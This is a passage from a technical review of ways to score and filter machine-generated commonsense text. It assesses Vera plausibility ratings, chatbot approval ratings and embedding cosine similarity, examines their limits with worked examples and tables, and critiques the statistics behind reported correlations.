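| PIQA (physical tasks) | 1,838 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 70.4 | +2.6 | 88.5 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 | +0.7 | 80.1 |
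| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 | +0.6 | 92.4 |

The filter helped on every dataset, but the largest gains were on the two smallest datasets, where they amounted to ten and seven questions. Counting every question equally reduces the filter's average gain from 3.2 points to 2.0.

The reason the filter helps is less clear. All ten datasets are in Vera's training data, although the test questions were held out. Vera alone averages 84.2% on them, 13.5 points more than UnifiedQA with filtered statements. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore come from Vera's own ability to answer the questions. For example, dialysis is the correct answer to a QASC question about what can treat renal failure. If GPT-3 wrote that ibuprofen treats kidney failure, Vera could reject the statement because it closely resembles a wrong answer to the question. Filtering would then be an indirect way of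 using Vera to answer the questions, and it would help less on questions Vera can't answer.

The table offers some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that Vera mainly passed on its own answers. If it did, the filter should help most where Vera is furthest ahead of UnifiedQA. On WinoGrande, Vera is 36 points ahead, but the filter adds only 0.6 points. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between Vera's lead and the filter's gain is about −0.1. However, the filter can only choose among the statements it receives, and few of GPT-3's statements may have favoured either option on WinoGrande.

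Running the same test on datasets outside Vera's training data would help settle the question. It would also help to drop the same number of statements at random, because removing statements can change the model's answers however they are chosen. Liu and colleagues report neither comparison, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Vera's choice of statements.

Vera was tested directly on 591 statements generated by Rainier, none of which were in its training data. People had labelled 72% of them correct. Vera separated correct from incorrect statements about as well as the best general models it was compared with, including GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5. This suggests that Vera can judge unfamiliar generated statements, though without a clear advantage over general models. It beat every competitor on two other labelled collections, but its training data included statements from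 both. Similar overlap complicates the correlations reported by Bian and colleagues, since 17 of their 28 datasets are in Vera's training data.

### Plausibility, truth, relevance and usefulness

A statement can be plausible but false, as the eclipse example shows, or implausible but true in a particular case. For example, a dropped wine glass usually breaks, but it may bounce if it lands on a trampoline.

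Plausibility is also different from relevance. For a question about where adults use glue sticks, Vicuna wrote a story about a friend gluing a decoration to a cake in her kitchen. The story is relevant but implausible, since people don't normally put craft glue on food. Vera still gave it 0.66, though Vera isn't intended to rate whole stories.

A text can be plausible, true and relevant but still point towards the wrong answer. One of ChatGPT's rules for the glue stick question was "Adults often engage in arts and crafts activities at home." This is reasonable, but it suggests "kitchen drawer", and the correct option is "office".

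The answer a benchmark marks as correct is not always the one people rate as most plausible. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings for 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. People rated each answer option separately, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with five ratings per option. In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer.

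One question is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the benchmark's correct answer. The researchers inspected such questions and found that the most common problems were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question.

Always choosing the option that people rate most plausible would therefore score about 78% on these samples. Vera scores about the same, with 80.1% on Social IQa and 78.0% on CommonsenseQA, but it was trained on the benchmarks' own labels. Its ratings may partly reflect what benchmark writers consider correct, which would make them better predictors of benchmark accuracy but not better measures of common sense.

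Generated text can change how plausible an answer seems. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answer options, then collected ratings from people and 17 models. One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The official answer is "bedroom", and the argument against it is that many people share their bedrooms.

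On Social IQa, arguments against the correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points among people and 1.70 among OpenAI's models. Arguments for a wrong option raised its rating by 0.47 points among people and 0.88 among the models. The arguments added no information about the situation and only pointed to circumstances that might apply. A model's rating of a long explanation may therefore depend partly on how persuasive the explanation is.

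### Yes-or-no ratings from a chatbot

A simpler way to get a commonsense rating is to ask a chatbot. Bian and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,800 stories and 2,800 rules from each of three models and asked whether each text agreed with common sense, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. They also labelled a sample of 50 stories and 50 rules from each model by hand.

| Writing model | Kind of text | Approved by ChatGPT (%) | Approved by the researchers (%) |
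|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Stories | 99.42 | 96 |
| ChatGPT | Rules | 98.56 | 90 |
| Vicuna | Stories | 98.82 | 94 |
| Vicuna | Rules | 96.21 | 92 |
| Alpaca | Stories | 95.39 | 88 |
| Alpaca | Rules | 93.25 | 78 |

ChatGPT approved almost everything, including all but about 16 of its own 2,800 stories. The researchers were stricter in every row, but 14 of the 15 possible pairs of rows had the same order in both sets of approval rates. The ratings may therefore be adequate for comparing kinds of text, which is all Bian and colleagues used them for.

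They are nearly useless for choosing individual texts. Let p be the share of texts that the chatbot approves and q the smaller share that lead to correct answers. The correlation between approval and correctness is highest if every rejected text led to a wrong answer, and then it equals

r_max = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

If 60% of texts lead to correct answers, an approval rate of 99.42% allows a correlation of at most 0.09, and a rate of 93.25% allows at most 0.33. These limits assume that the chatbot never rejects a text that leads to a correct answer, so real correlations would be lower. Averaging over datasets doesn't help much, because with 100 stories per dataset and an approval rate of 99.42%, the typical dataset has one rejection or none.

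A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a model is. For GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues calculated a graded rating from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. ChatGPT's interface didn't provide these probabilities, so they recorded its answers as 1 or 0 and broke ties at random. On the datasets in Vera's training data, GPT-3.5 chose the correct option 75.4% of the time and ChatGPT 62.1%. The researchers caution that their method may have underestimated ChatGPT.

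Newer models and direct comparisons can produce equally lopsided ratings. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge model to compare stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by other models. The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people chose it in 55.2%. All five versions of the judge had the same bias, which was partly associated with surface style.

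### How far people and models agree

People agree only moderately about plausibility. Palta and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.46 for Social IQa and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA. Social situations were probably harder to judge than general facts. When people disagree this much, no rating can agree closely with all of them.

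*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compared 35 models with 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Each respondent said whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person on a measure that combined agreeing with the majority and predicting its view.

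The researchers also scored each statement by how closely a group agreed on it and how well the group's members predicted the majority view. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would say yes. The scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their statement scores clustered at the extremes.

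These figures suggest that a single model is a poor guide to how contested a statement is. A regression that combined all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, compared with at most 17% for any one model, so averaging ratings from several models may be better than relying on one. The figures don't directly measure agreement about plausibility, however, because a statement that everyone rejects also scores as highly shared common sense.

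More recent models do better on a narrower task. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) generated sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, a person catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, which is clearly plausible for a goalie, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and clearly implausible for a ballerina. Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 sentences. Of the six models tested, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

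The best model classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences correctly. People disagreed most about sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible. A filter that keeps everything rated above 0.5 has its cut-off in this region, so statements just above and below it may differ little in quality.

A model may also contain information about plausibility without using it well. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal representations reflect human judgements of how plausible events are. However, *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) found that plausibility strongly influenced how 86 Turkish speakers interpreted ambiguous sentences but had only weak, unstable or reversed effects on three language models.

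### Plausibility as a small change in meaning

In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced ComPaSS, a method that needs no training on labelled statements. It relies on people's tendency to leave obvious details unsaid. Adding "black" to "There is a penguin" changes the meaning little, because listeners already imagine a black and white bird, but adding "green" changes it more.

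ComPaSS ranks possible details by adding each one to a sentence and measuring the embedding similarity between the original sentence and the new one.

The researchers compared these rankings with data on the colours, shapes and materials of objects and with human preferences among answers to everyday questions. The table gives Spearman correlations. CoDa is a separate dataset of object colours.

| Method | CoDa colours | Other colours | Shapes | Materials | Everyday questions |
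|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2, asked in words | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| ComPaSS with a Qwen2 encoder | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

With the Qwen2 encoder, ComPaSS matches Vera on colours and everyday questions and clearly beats it on shapes. There were only 55 everyday questions, so small differences in the last column mean little. EVA-CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and captions, does best on visual properties. Text can be misleading about these properties. For example, writers mention black sheep far more often than such sheep occur, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated how common they are.

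Cui and colleagues note that ComPaSS only compares candidates and can't determine whether a statement is plausible in absolute terms. It also requires a version of the sentence without the detail in question. This version is easy to write for a sentence about a penguin's colour, but harder for "Water expands when it turns to ice", where a user must first decide which part is the detail.

ComPaSS may also be poorly suited to choosing text that helps a model answer questions, a use the researchers didn't test. It gives its highest scores to details that add almost nothing to what a reader would already assume, but a model about to answer wrongly needs information it wouldn't infer on its own.

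## Embedding similarity

ComPaSS uses embedding similarity to judge plausibility, but researchers more often use it to measure how close a generated text is to a question or a known answer. The result depends heavily on the choice of encoder and comparison text.

### From text to vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector of several hundred or more numbers for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. It then combines these vectors into one for the whole text, usually by averaging them. Some encoders instead keep only the vector of the last token, or of a special token at the start.

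The method of combining token vectors into one embedding can affect how well similarity scores correlate with human ratings. In *SEMSCORE*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) scored twelve language models by how similar their responses were to reference responses. With one general-purpose encoder, the models' average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 when the token vectors were averaged, and at 0.89 when only the starting token's vector was used.

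BERT, an encoder released in 2018, learned mainly by predicting missing words. That task doesn't require texts with similar meanings to have pooled vectors that point the same way, so sentence encoders are trained further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases, or questions and their answers. The training loss typically has the same form as Vera's contrastive loss, but it makes each text more similar to its partner than to the other texts in the batch, rather than grouping texts by truth. The encoder that Aynetdinov and Akbik recommend, all-mpnet-base-v2, learned from a billion sentence pairs.

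The cosine itself is simple to compute:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ² )

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per text and gave the frozen bottle question the vector (2, 1, 2), the statement that water expands (1, 2, 2), and the statement about sand (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. To find the cosine of two vectors, multiply their matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the lengths, which is 9 here. For the question and the water statement, the sum is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. For the question and the sand statement, the sum is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44. Doubling every number in a vector would change neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction.

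### Why unrelated texts can look alike

Suppose the encoder adds a fourth number, 20, to every vector. The cosines become 408/409 and 404/409, or 0.998 and 0.988. The water statement is still closer to the question, but the gap has shrunk from 0.44 to 0.01. Vectors that cluster around a few directions like this are called anisotropic.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the effect in 19 encoders. The table shows six of them.

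| Encoder | Further training on text pairs | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.954 | 8.4 |
| BERT | No | 0.549 | 1.5 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2 |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.2 |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 | 0.3 |

Parupudi found that cosine performed badly because a few directions dominated the vectors. A high average cosine doesn't necessarily make the ranking of scores worse. E5-large has a higher average than BERT, but no single coordinate dominates its vectors. In the nine encoders with the most dominant coordinates, including BERT, removing the ten strongest directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine and the correct labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten encoders, removing them slightly lowered the average correlation.

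Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that BERT's cosine similarities also understate how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. The bias remained after they controlled for words with several meanings.

The same cosine can mean different things with different encoders, because each encoder has its own range. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six sentence encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 kept 17.5% of all pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Yet the six encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. Fitting an increasing function to each encoder's scores made the cut-offs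 comparable, but this kind of recalibration keeps the pairs in the same order, so the top tenth stays the same.

The range of similarities matters when a filter adds similarity to another score, such as the commonsense rating in Bian and colleagues' filter. If all similarities fall in a narrow range, the total depends mostly on the rating. With the four-number vectors above, a 0.02 difference in the rating would outweigh the entire difference in similarity between the statement about water and the one about sand.

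### When the scale is arbitrary

A cosine can also depend on a scale that training never fixed. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for a simple kind of recommender system, which predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum in the numerator of the cosine). In this invented example, someone divides the first number of every user's vector by 4 and multiplies the first number of every film's vector by 4:

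| Version | User | Film A | Film B | Predicted score, A | Predicted score, B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 6 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Rescaled | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, −2) | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |

Every prediction stays the same, but two films that looked like near opposites now look alike. In general, if P holds the user vectors and Q the item vectors, then for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal

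(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PQᵀ

Regularisation, the penalty that discourages large numbers, determines whether training settles on one D. A penalty on the product of the two learned matrices allows many choices of D. In an extreme case, one of these gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Penalising each matrix separately makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity.

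Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because such networks combine several kinds of regularisation. One remedy they propose is to train directly on the cosine, as sentence encoders do. Rescaling the vectors would then change the training loss, so their scale would no longer be arbitrary. The warning is more relevant to raw BERT vectors than to sentence encoders, since BERT's training never uses their cosines.

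### Four comparisons with one name

"Embedding similarity" can refer to at least four comparisons, which require different materials and provide different evidence about accuracy.

| Generated text compared with | What it requires | What a high score suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The question only | The text is on topic | Whether the text supports the right answer |
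| A reference answer | An answer key | The text gives the correct answer | Small changes that reverse the meaning; correct answers in other words |
| A reference explanation | A written explanation | The text covers the same points | One wrong step; a sound explanation that takes another route |
| Another set of texts, as a whole | A trusted set | The sets have a similar mix of subjects and styles | Which individual texts are correct |

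Only the comparison with the question is possible when the answer is unknown, but a text can be close to a question in different ways. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity, as between a dog and a wolf, from relatedness, as between a dog and a bone. Helpful knowledge is often related to a question without resembling it. For example, the fact that water expands when it freezes can help explain a cracked bottle. Embeddings mix similarity and relatedness. On 659 word pairs, cosines from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a rank correlation of 0.35 with human ratings of similarity and 0.18 with ratings of relatedness. However, these results are for single words, and whole sentences give an encoder more information.

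Comparing explanations is harder than comparing short answers, because an explanation can mostly match another and still have one wrong step. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) found that embeddings of students' worked solutions contained some information about their grades, but highly similar solutions didn't reliably deserve the same grade. In *SEFORA* (2026), a study of written feedback on student essays, cosine similarities from two small encoders correlated below 0.3 with annotators' judgements of whether two pieces of feedback were alike. The highest correlation, 0.67, came from text-embedding-3-large and required adding a description of the material before each text.

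### Negation, numbers and copied questions

Negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it may change nearly every word. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people rated as 0.96 similar to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine sentence encoders gave the original a higher cosine similarity with its negation than with this paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. For gte-base, one of the eight, the similarity was 0.94 with the negation and 0.82 with the paraphrase.

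This example is worse than average. Across sentence pairs that people rated at least 0.8 similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it scored higher close to half the time.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether shared wording explains such errors. In naturally written texts, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a faithful rewrite about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal was closer to the original than the rewrite was. Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. The two best encoders told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so their vectors contain information about negation, but differences in wording have a larger effect on the cosine. The test used only 80 pairs of texts, all from one project.

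Frias tested a widely available answer grader, which accepts a response if its cosine similarity with the reference answer is at least 0.8. The grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. A separate check, meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning, missed all 56 harmful changes. One of these changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

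*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) makes encoders more sensitive to negation by training them on sets of contrasting sentences. But *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) finds that encoders trained to be sensitive to negation and to who did what to whom become worse at searching unfamiliar material. Cao avoids this by giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation, but only for tasks that need it.

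Changing only the number in an answer tests similarity to a question more directly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 finance questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each had a correct answer ("Investor Alice owns a 20% stake") and an incorrect one that differed only in its number ("Investor Alice owns a 5% stake"). They counted how often the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the average was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models did somewhat better, and the best result was 74%, for decimals such as 0.8. For four-digit whole numbers, the average was 50%.

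If the encoder treats both texts the same way, a text that merely repeats the question has the same vector as the question, so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value, even though the text adds nothing. Near copies probably score highly too. In Frias's tests, every encoder separated closely worded pairs from differently worded ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. For the bottle question, "A sealed glass bottle full of water is in the freezer" would therefore probably outscore the more helpful statement, "Water expands when it turns to ice". Setting a maximum similarity as well as a minimum would exclude exact copies, but it might also exclude good statements that reuse the question's words.

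### Agreement with human judgements of answers

When a reference answer is available, embedding similarity can be used to grade answers automatically. Testing this method fairly requires a definition of when an answer that differs from the reference should count as correct. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) accept a candidate answer if, given the question and its context, it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive.

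A more informative answer can replace a vague one, but the reverse isn't always true. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference. Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" in answer to "Which teachers are retiring?", but not in answer to "Who works in this building?"

Bulian and colleagues collected about 23,000 human ratings of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, leaving out answers that matched a reference exactly. Two raters of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. The table shows how often automatic methods agreed with people on the test set. BERTScore matches each token vector in one text with the most similar one in the other text, instead of pooling the vectors. The trained matcher is a BERT model trained on human ratings, and it reads the question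 along with both answers.

| Method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Always judging the answer not equivalent | 54.7 |
| BERTScore, with the best cut-off | 70.9 |
| Word overlap, with the best cut-off | 82.9 |
| Trained matcher | 89.8 |

Word overlap beat BERTScore by 12 points, so comparing vectors isn't always better than comparing words. The answers were short phrases copied from a passage, which favours word overlap.

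Vectors are more useful when a correct answer shares no words with the reference, since word overlap is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) tested such pairs (for example, "UV" and "ultraviolet") separately in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*. The table gives Pearson correlations with human judgements for two question collections, SQuAD and NQ-open. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and outputs a score without producing a separate vector for each.

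| Method | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Cosine of sentence vectors | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Cosine similarity between embeddings finds some correct answers that word overlap misses, but it is least reliable when an answer shares few words with the reference. It is particularly weak on names. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) reports that neither cross-encoders nor trained versions of BERTScore handle them well.

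More recent results depend on how much the wrong answers differ from the correct ones. In *From Small to Large* (2026), medical answers that a judge model marked correct averaged a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the reference, while those marked incorrect averaged 0.28. A wrong diagnosis usually names a different disease, which is easy to detect with an encoder. Longer answers to school examinations are harder to score this way. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a completely wrong mathematics answer received a BERTScore of 0.70. On one Greek examination, a small Llama model averaged 66% under BERTScore but 31% under a judge model. The BERTScore averages for all the models on both examinations were between 64% and 71%, which leaves little room to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

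The correlation also varied with the type of prompt. In the user study by Wu and colleagues, it was 0.91 for cosines between a Llama model's answers to questions about a short story, but 0.70 for prompts that people had sent to chatbots.

Correlations are much higher when scores are averaged for each model. Aynetdinov and Akbik compared twelve models this way, and average similarity scores from all-mpnet-base-v2 correlated at 0.97 with average human ratings. But the models ranged from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they were easy to rank, and even a version of ROUGE reached 0.93.

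Some researchers still label answers right or wrong by applying a cut-off to similarity scores. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compares this criterion with several others. Trained graders are a better option where they are available. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained an encoder on a million combinations of question, candidate answer and reference, so the encoder, unlike plain cosine similarity, learned which differences between answers matter. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the encoder's verdicts were more than 90% accurate for nearly every model tested.

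### On topic but wrong

A reference answer at least contains the information that separates right from wrong. A question leaves that information out, which limits what similarity to the question can reveal. Let q, a and b be the vectors of a question, a right answer and a wrong answer, each scaled to length 1. The difference between the two similarities is

cos(q, a) − cos(q, b) = q · (a − b)

If the answers differ by one detail, a − b is short. When the cosine between them is 0.96, its length is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. In a space of 768 dimensions, a vector of that length in a random direction would typically change the similarity by about 0.01. This change favours the right answer only if the encoder has learned which answer is right. A text about another subject is much farther from both answers and lacks the features they share with the question.

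*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) found this contrast when comparing answers with source documents. This should be an easier test than comparing answers with questions, since the documents contain the relevant facts. The score combined embedding distance with two related measures, and higher values meant a poorer match. When the wrong answers were taken from other questions, they averaged 0.49 and the correct answers averaged 0.11, with no overlap between the groups. When ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers to the same questions, the wrong answers averaged 0.33 and the correct ones 0.30. If the scores are normally distributed, these averages and the spread of the scores imply an AUROC of about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

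When the cut-off was set to catch 95% of ChatGPT's errors, embedding distance alone also rejected every correct answer. Text-embedding-3-large did no better than a much smaller encoder. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the answers, caught 67% of the errors and wrongly rejected only 7% of the correct answers. Sinha estimates that embedding distance would have rejected about 78% of the correct answers while catching the same share of errors.

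Similarity to a question can reflect correctness to some extent. An encoder trained on many questions and their answers may learn some facts, and the 74% that Deng and colleagues measured for one number format is well above chance. But the score mostly reflects topic. Removing off-topic text can be worthwhile, given how much random sentences harmed the model without fine-tuning in Liu and colleagues' CommonsenseQA experiment. However, a capable generator given the question rarely produces text that far off topic, so such a filter would probably remove little of its output.

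## The correlations across 28 commonsense datasets

Bian and colleagues found that answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.612 with Vera's rating and 0.226 with embedding similarity. Whether these correlations justify using the two scores to choose stories for training depends on how the study produced them.

### Five texts for each question

The study compared stories, which describe a particular past experience, with rules, which state general knowledge. ChatGPT and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Alpaca, wrote five stories and five rules per question. Each rule was a short paragraph of simple sentences. The prompt described a person called Jane who remembers something relevant to the question but hasn't yet guessed the answer. The researchers used a named person because a model asked about its own past may reply that it has none. The models received the answer options,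 with instructions not to mention them in a story.

Each model then answered the questions under four conditions: with no text, with its stories, with its rules, and with both. The datasets had 29,326 questions in total, with 123 in the smallest and 4,352 in the largest.

The answering model read all five texts together and gave one answer, unlike in generated knowledge prompting. The results therefore show how useful a set of five stories was, but not which stories helped or hurt.

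### Where stories helped and where they hurt

Stories raised accuracy on 24 of the 28 datasets for Alpaca, 22 for Vicuna and only 11 for ChatGPT. The table gives average accuracy gains in percentage points, with datasets grouped by the study's labels.

| Datasets | Number | ChatGPT, stories | ChatGPT, rules | Vicuna, stories | Vicuna, rules | Alpaca, stories | Alpaca, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
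| Daily events | 5 | −3.6 | −5.3 | +2.5 | −1.0 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| School science | 7 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +6.3 | +10.0 | +4.2 | +2.9 |
| Negation | 3 | −3.7 | +4.2 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Other | 13 | +2.0 | +4.3 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| All | 28 | −0.2 | +1.8 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +2.4 | +2.2 |

The averages combine very different results. On COPA, a test of causes and effects, stories raised Vicuna's accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered Alpaca's by 5.4. Stories helped ChatGPT most on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous references, raising its accuracy by 8.8 points. They hurt it most on SWAG, a test of predicting how a scene continues, lowering its accuracy by 7.9 points.

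Bian and colleagues conclude that stories work better for questions about daily events and rules work better for science questions. On daily events, all three models did better with stories than with rules, although both lowered ChatGPT's accuracy. The conclusion about science rests mostly on Vicuna, which did better with rules on six of the seven science datasets. ChatGPT and Alpaca each did better with stories on four of the seven.

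In these averages, the kind of text rated more plausible did not generally improve accuracy more. Every model's stories scored higher on plausibility than its rules, both in ChatGPT's yes-or-no ratings and in the researchers' labels. But rules raised average accuracy more than stories did for ChatGPT and Vicuna, and almost as much for Alpaca.

### Errors that followed the stories

To find out how stories lead to wrong answers, the researchers examined questions that Vicuna answered correctly without text and incorrectly with its stories. They took ten such questions from each dataset, except for one that had only eight, and sorted the 1,390 stories for these questions by hand.

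| Problem | Share of stories (%) |
|---|---|
| The story drifts away from the question | 34.0 |
| The story is unusual or contains errors | 26.6 |
| The story is accurate, but the model answers wrongly | 18.6 |
| The story fits none of the answer options | 16.2 |
| The story emphasises a wrong option | 4.6 |

The two scores partly match these labels. Stories that drifted had significantly lower similarity to the question than the average story or stories with any other type of error. Unusual or incorrect stories had lower Vera ratings than average, as expected, but also lower similarity. A low similarity score therefore helps to detect drift, but doesn't cleanly separate it from implausibility. The remaining three types make up 39.4% of the stories, and there is little reason to expect either score to detect them. For example, an accurate, relevant story that the model misreads should score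 well on both.

The analysis covers only failures, so it can't show how much harm each problem does. Stories may drift just as often when the model answers correctly. Some answers might also have changed regardless of what the stories contained. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, a yes-or-no test, Vicuna scored 50.7% without text and 50.1% with stories, both close to chance. When a model is nearly guessing, almost any change to the prompt can turn a lucky right answer into a wrong one.

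### What one point represents

Bian and colleagues describe their correlations as dataset-level and report p < 0.001 for Vera's rating and p = 0.003 for similarity. If each dataset supplied one point, the similarity correlation of 0.226 would have a p-value of 0.25. The plots in the appendix show two points for each dataset, one for stories and one for rules, which makes 56 points and a p-value of 0.09. Including all three models makes 168 points, and the standard formula gives the reported 0.003. The paper doesn't state the number of points, but 168 is the natural count that fits.

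| Score | Correlation | Variance accounted for | 95% interval with 168 independent points | 95% interval with 28 independent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's rating | 0.612 | 37% | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| BERT similarity | 0.226 | 5% | 0.08 to 0.36 | −0.16 to 0.55 |

Since the 168 points aren't independent, the wider intervals are probably more accurate. Vera's correlation is clearly positive with either set of intervals, but the correlation for similarity may well be zero. Vera's advantage over similarity is also uncertain. With 28 points, a rough test that treats the two coefficients as independent gives a p-value of 0.09 for the difference.

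### From a correlation to a cause

The practical hope is that replacing a text with a better-scored one will produce better answers. To get there from these correlations, one has to accept all of the following:

1. Texts with higher scores go with higher accuracy across datasets.
2. Differences between datasets or models don't explain the pattern.
3. High accuracy with a text means that the text helped.
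4. The score measures the quality of the text.
5. What holds for averages over datasets also holds for texts about the same question.

For Vera's rating, the correlation itself is good evidence of a pattern across datasets. The other steps are much weaker.

### Differences between datasets and models

Twelve of the 28 datasets have two answer options, and most of the others have four or more. The accuracy expected from random guessing (the chance level) correlates with accuracy after reading stories at 0.69 for Alpaca, 0.53 for Vicuna and 0.15 for ChatGPT. Chance level can inflate the correlation between Vera's ratings and accuracy only if the ratings also vary with the number of options. Even if ratings and chance level correlated at 0.5, chance level would contribute only about 0.27 for Vicuna (0.5 × 0.53), so the number of options is unlikely to explain the whole correlation of 0.612.

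Pooling the three models could also produce some of the correlation. ChatGPT answers far more questions correctly than Alpaca does, and according to the yes-or-no ratings it also writes more plausible text. Differences between models account for 51% of the variance in accuracy among the 84 combinations of model and dataset with stories. If they also accounted for 20% of the variance in Vera's ratings, they could contribute up to √(0.51 × 0.20), or 0.32, to the correlation, even if plausibility had no effect on any model's answers. Separate correlations for each model would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

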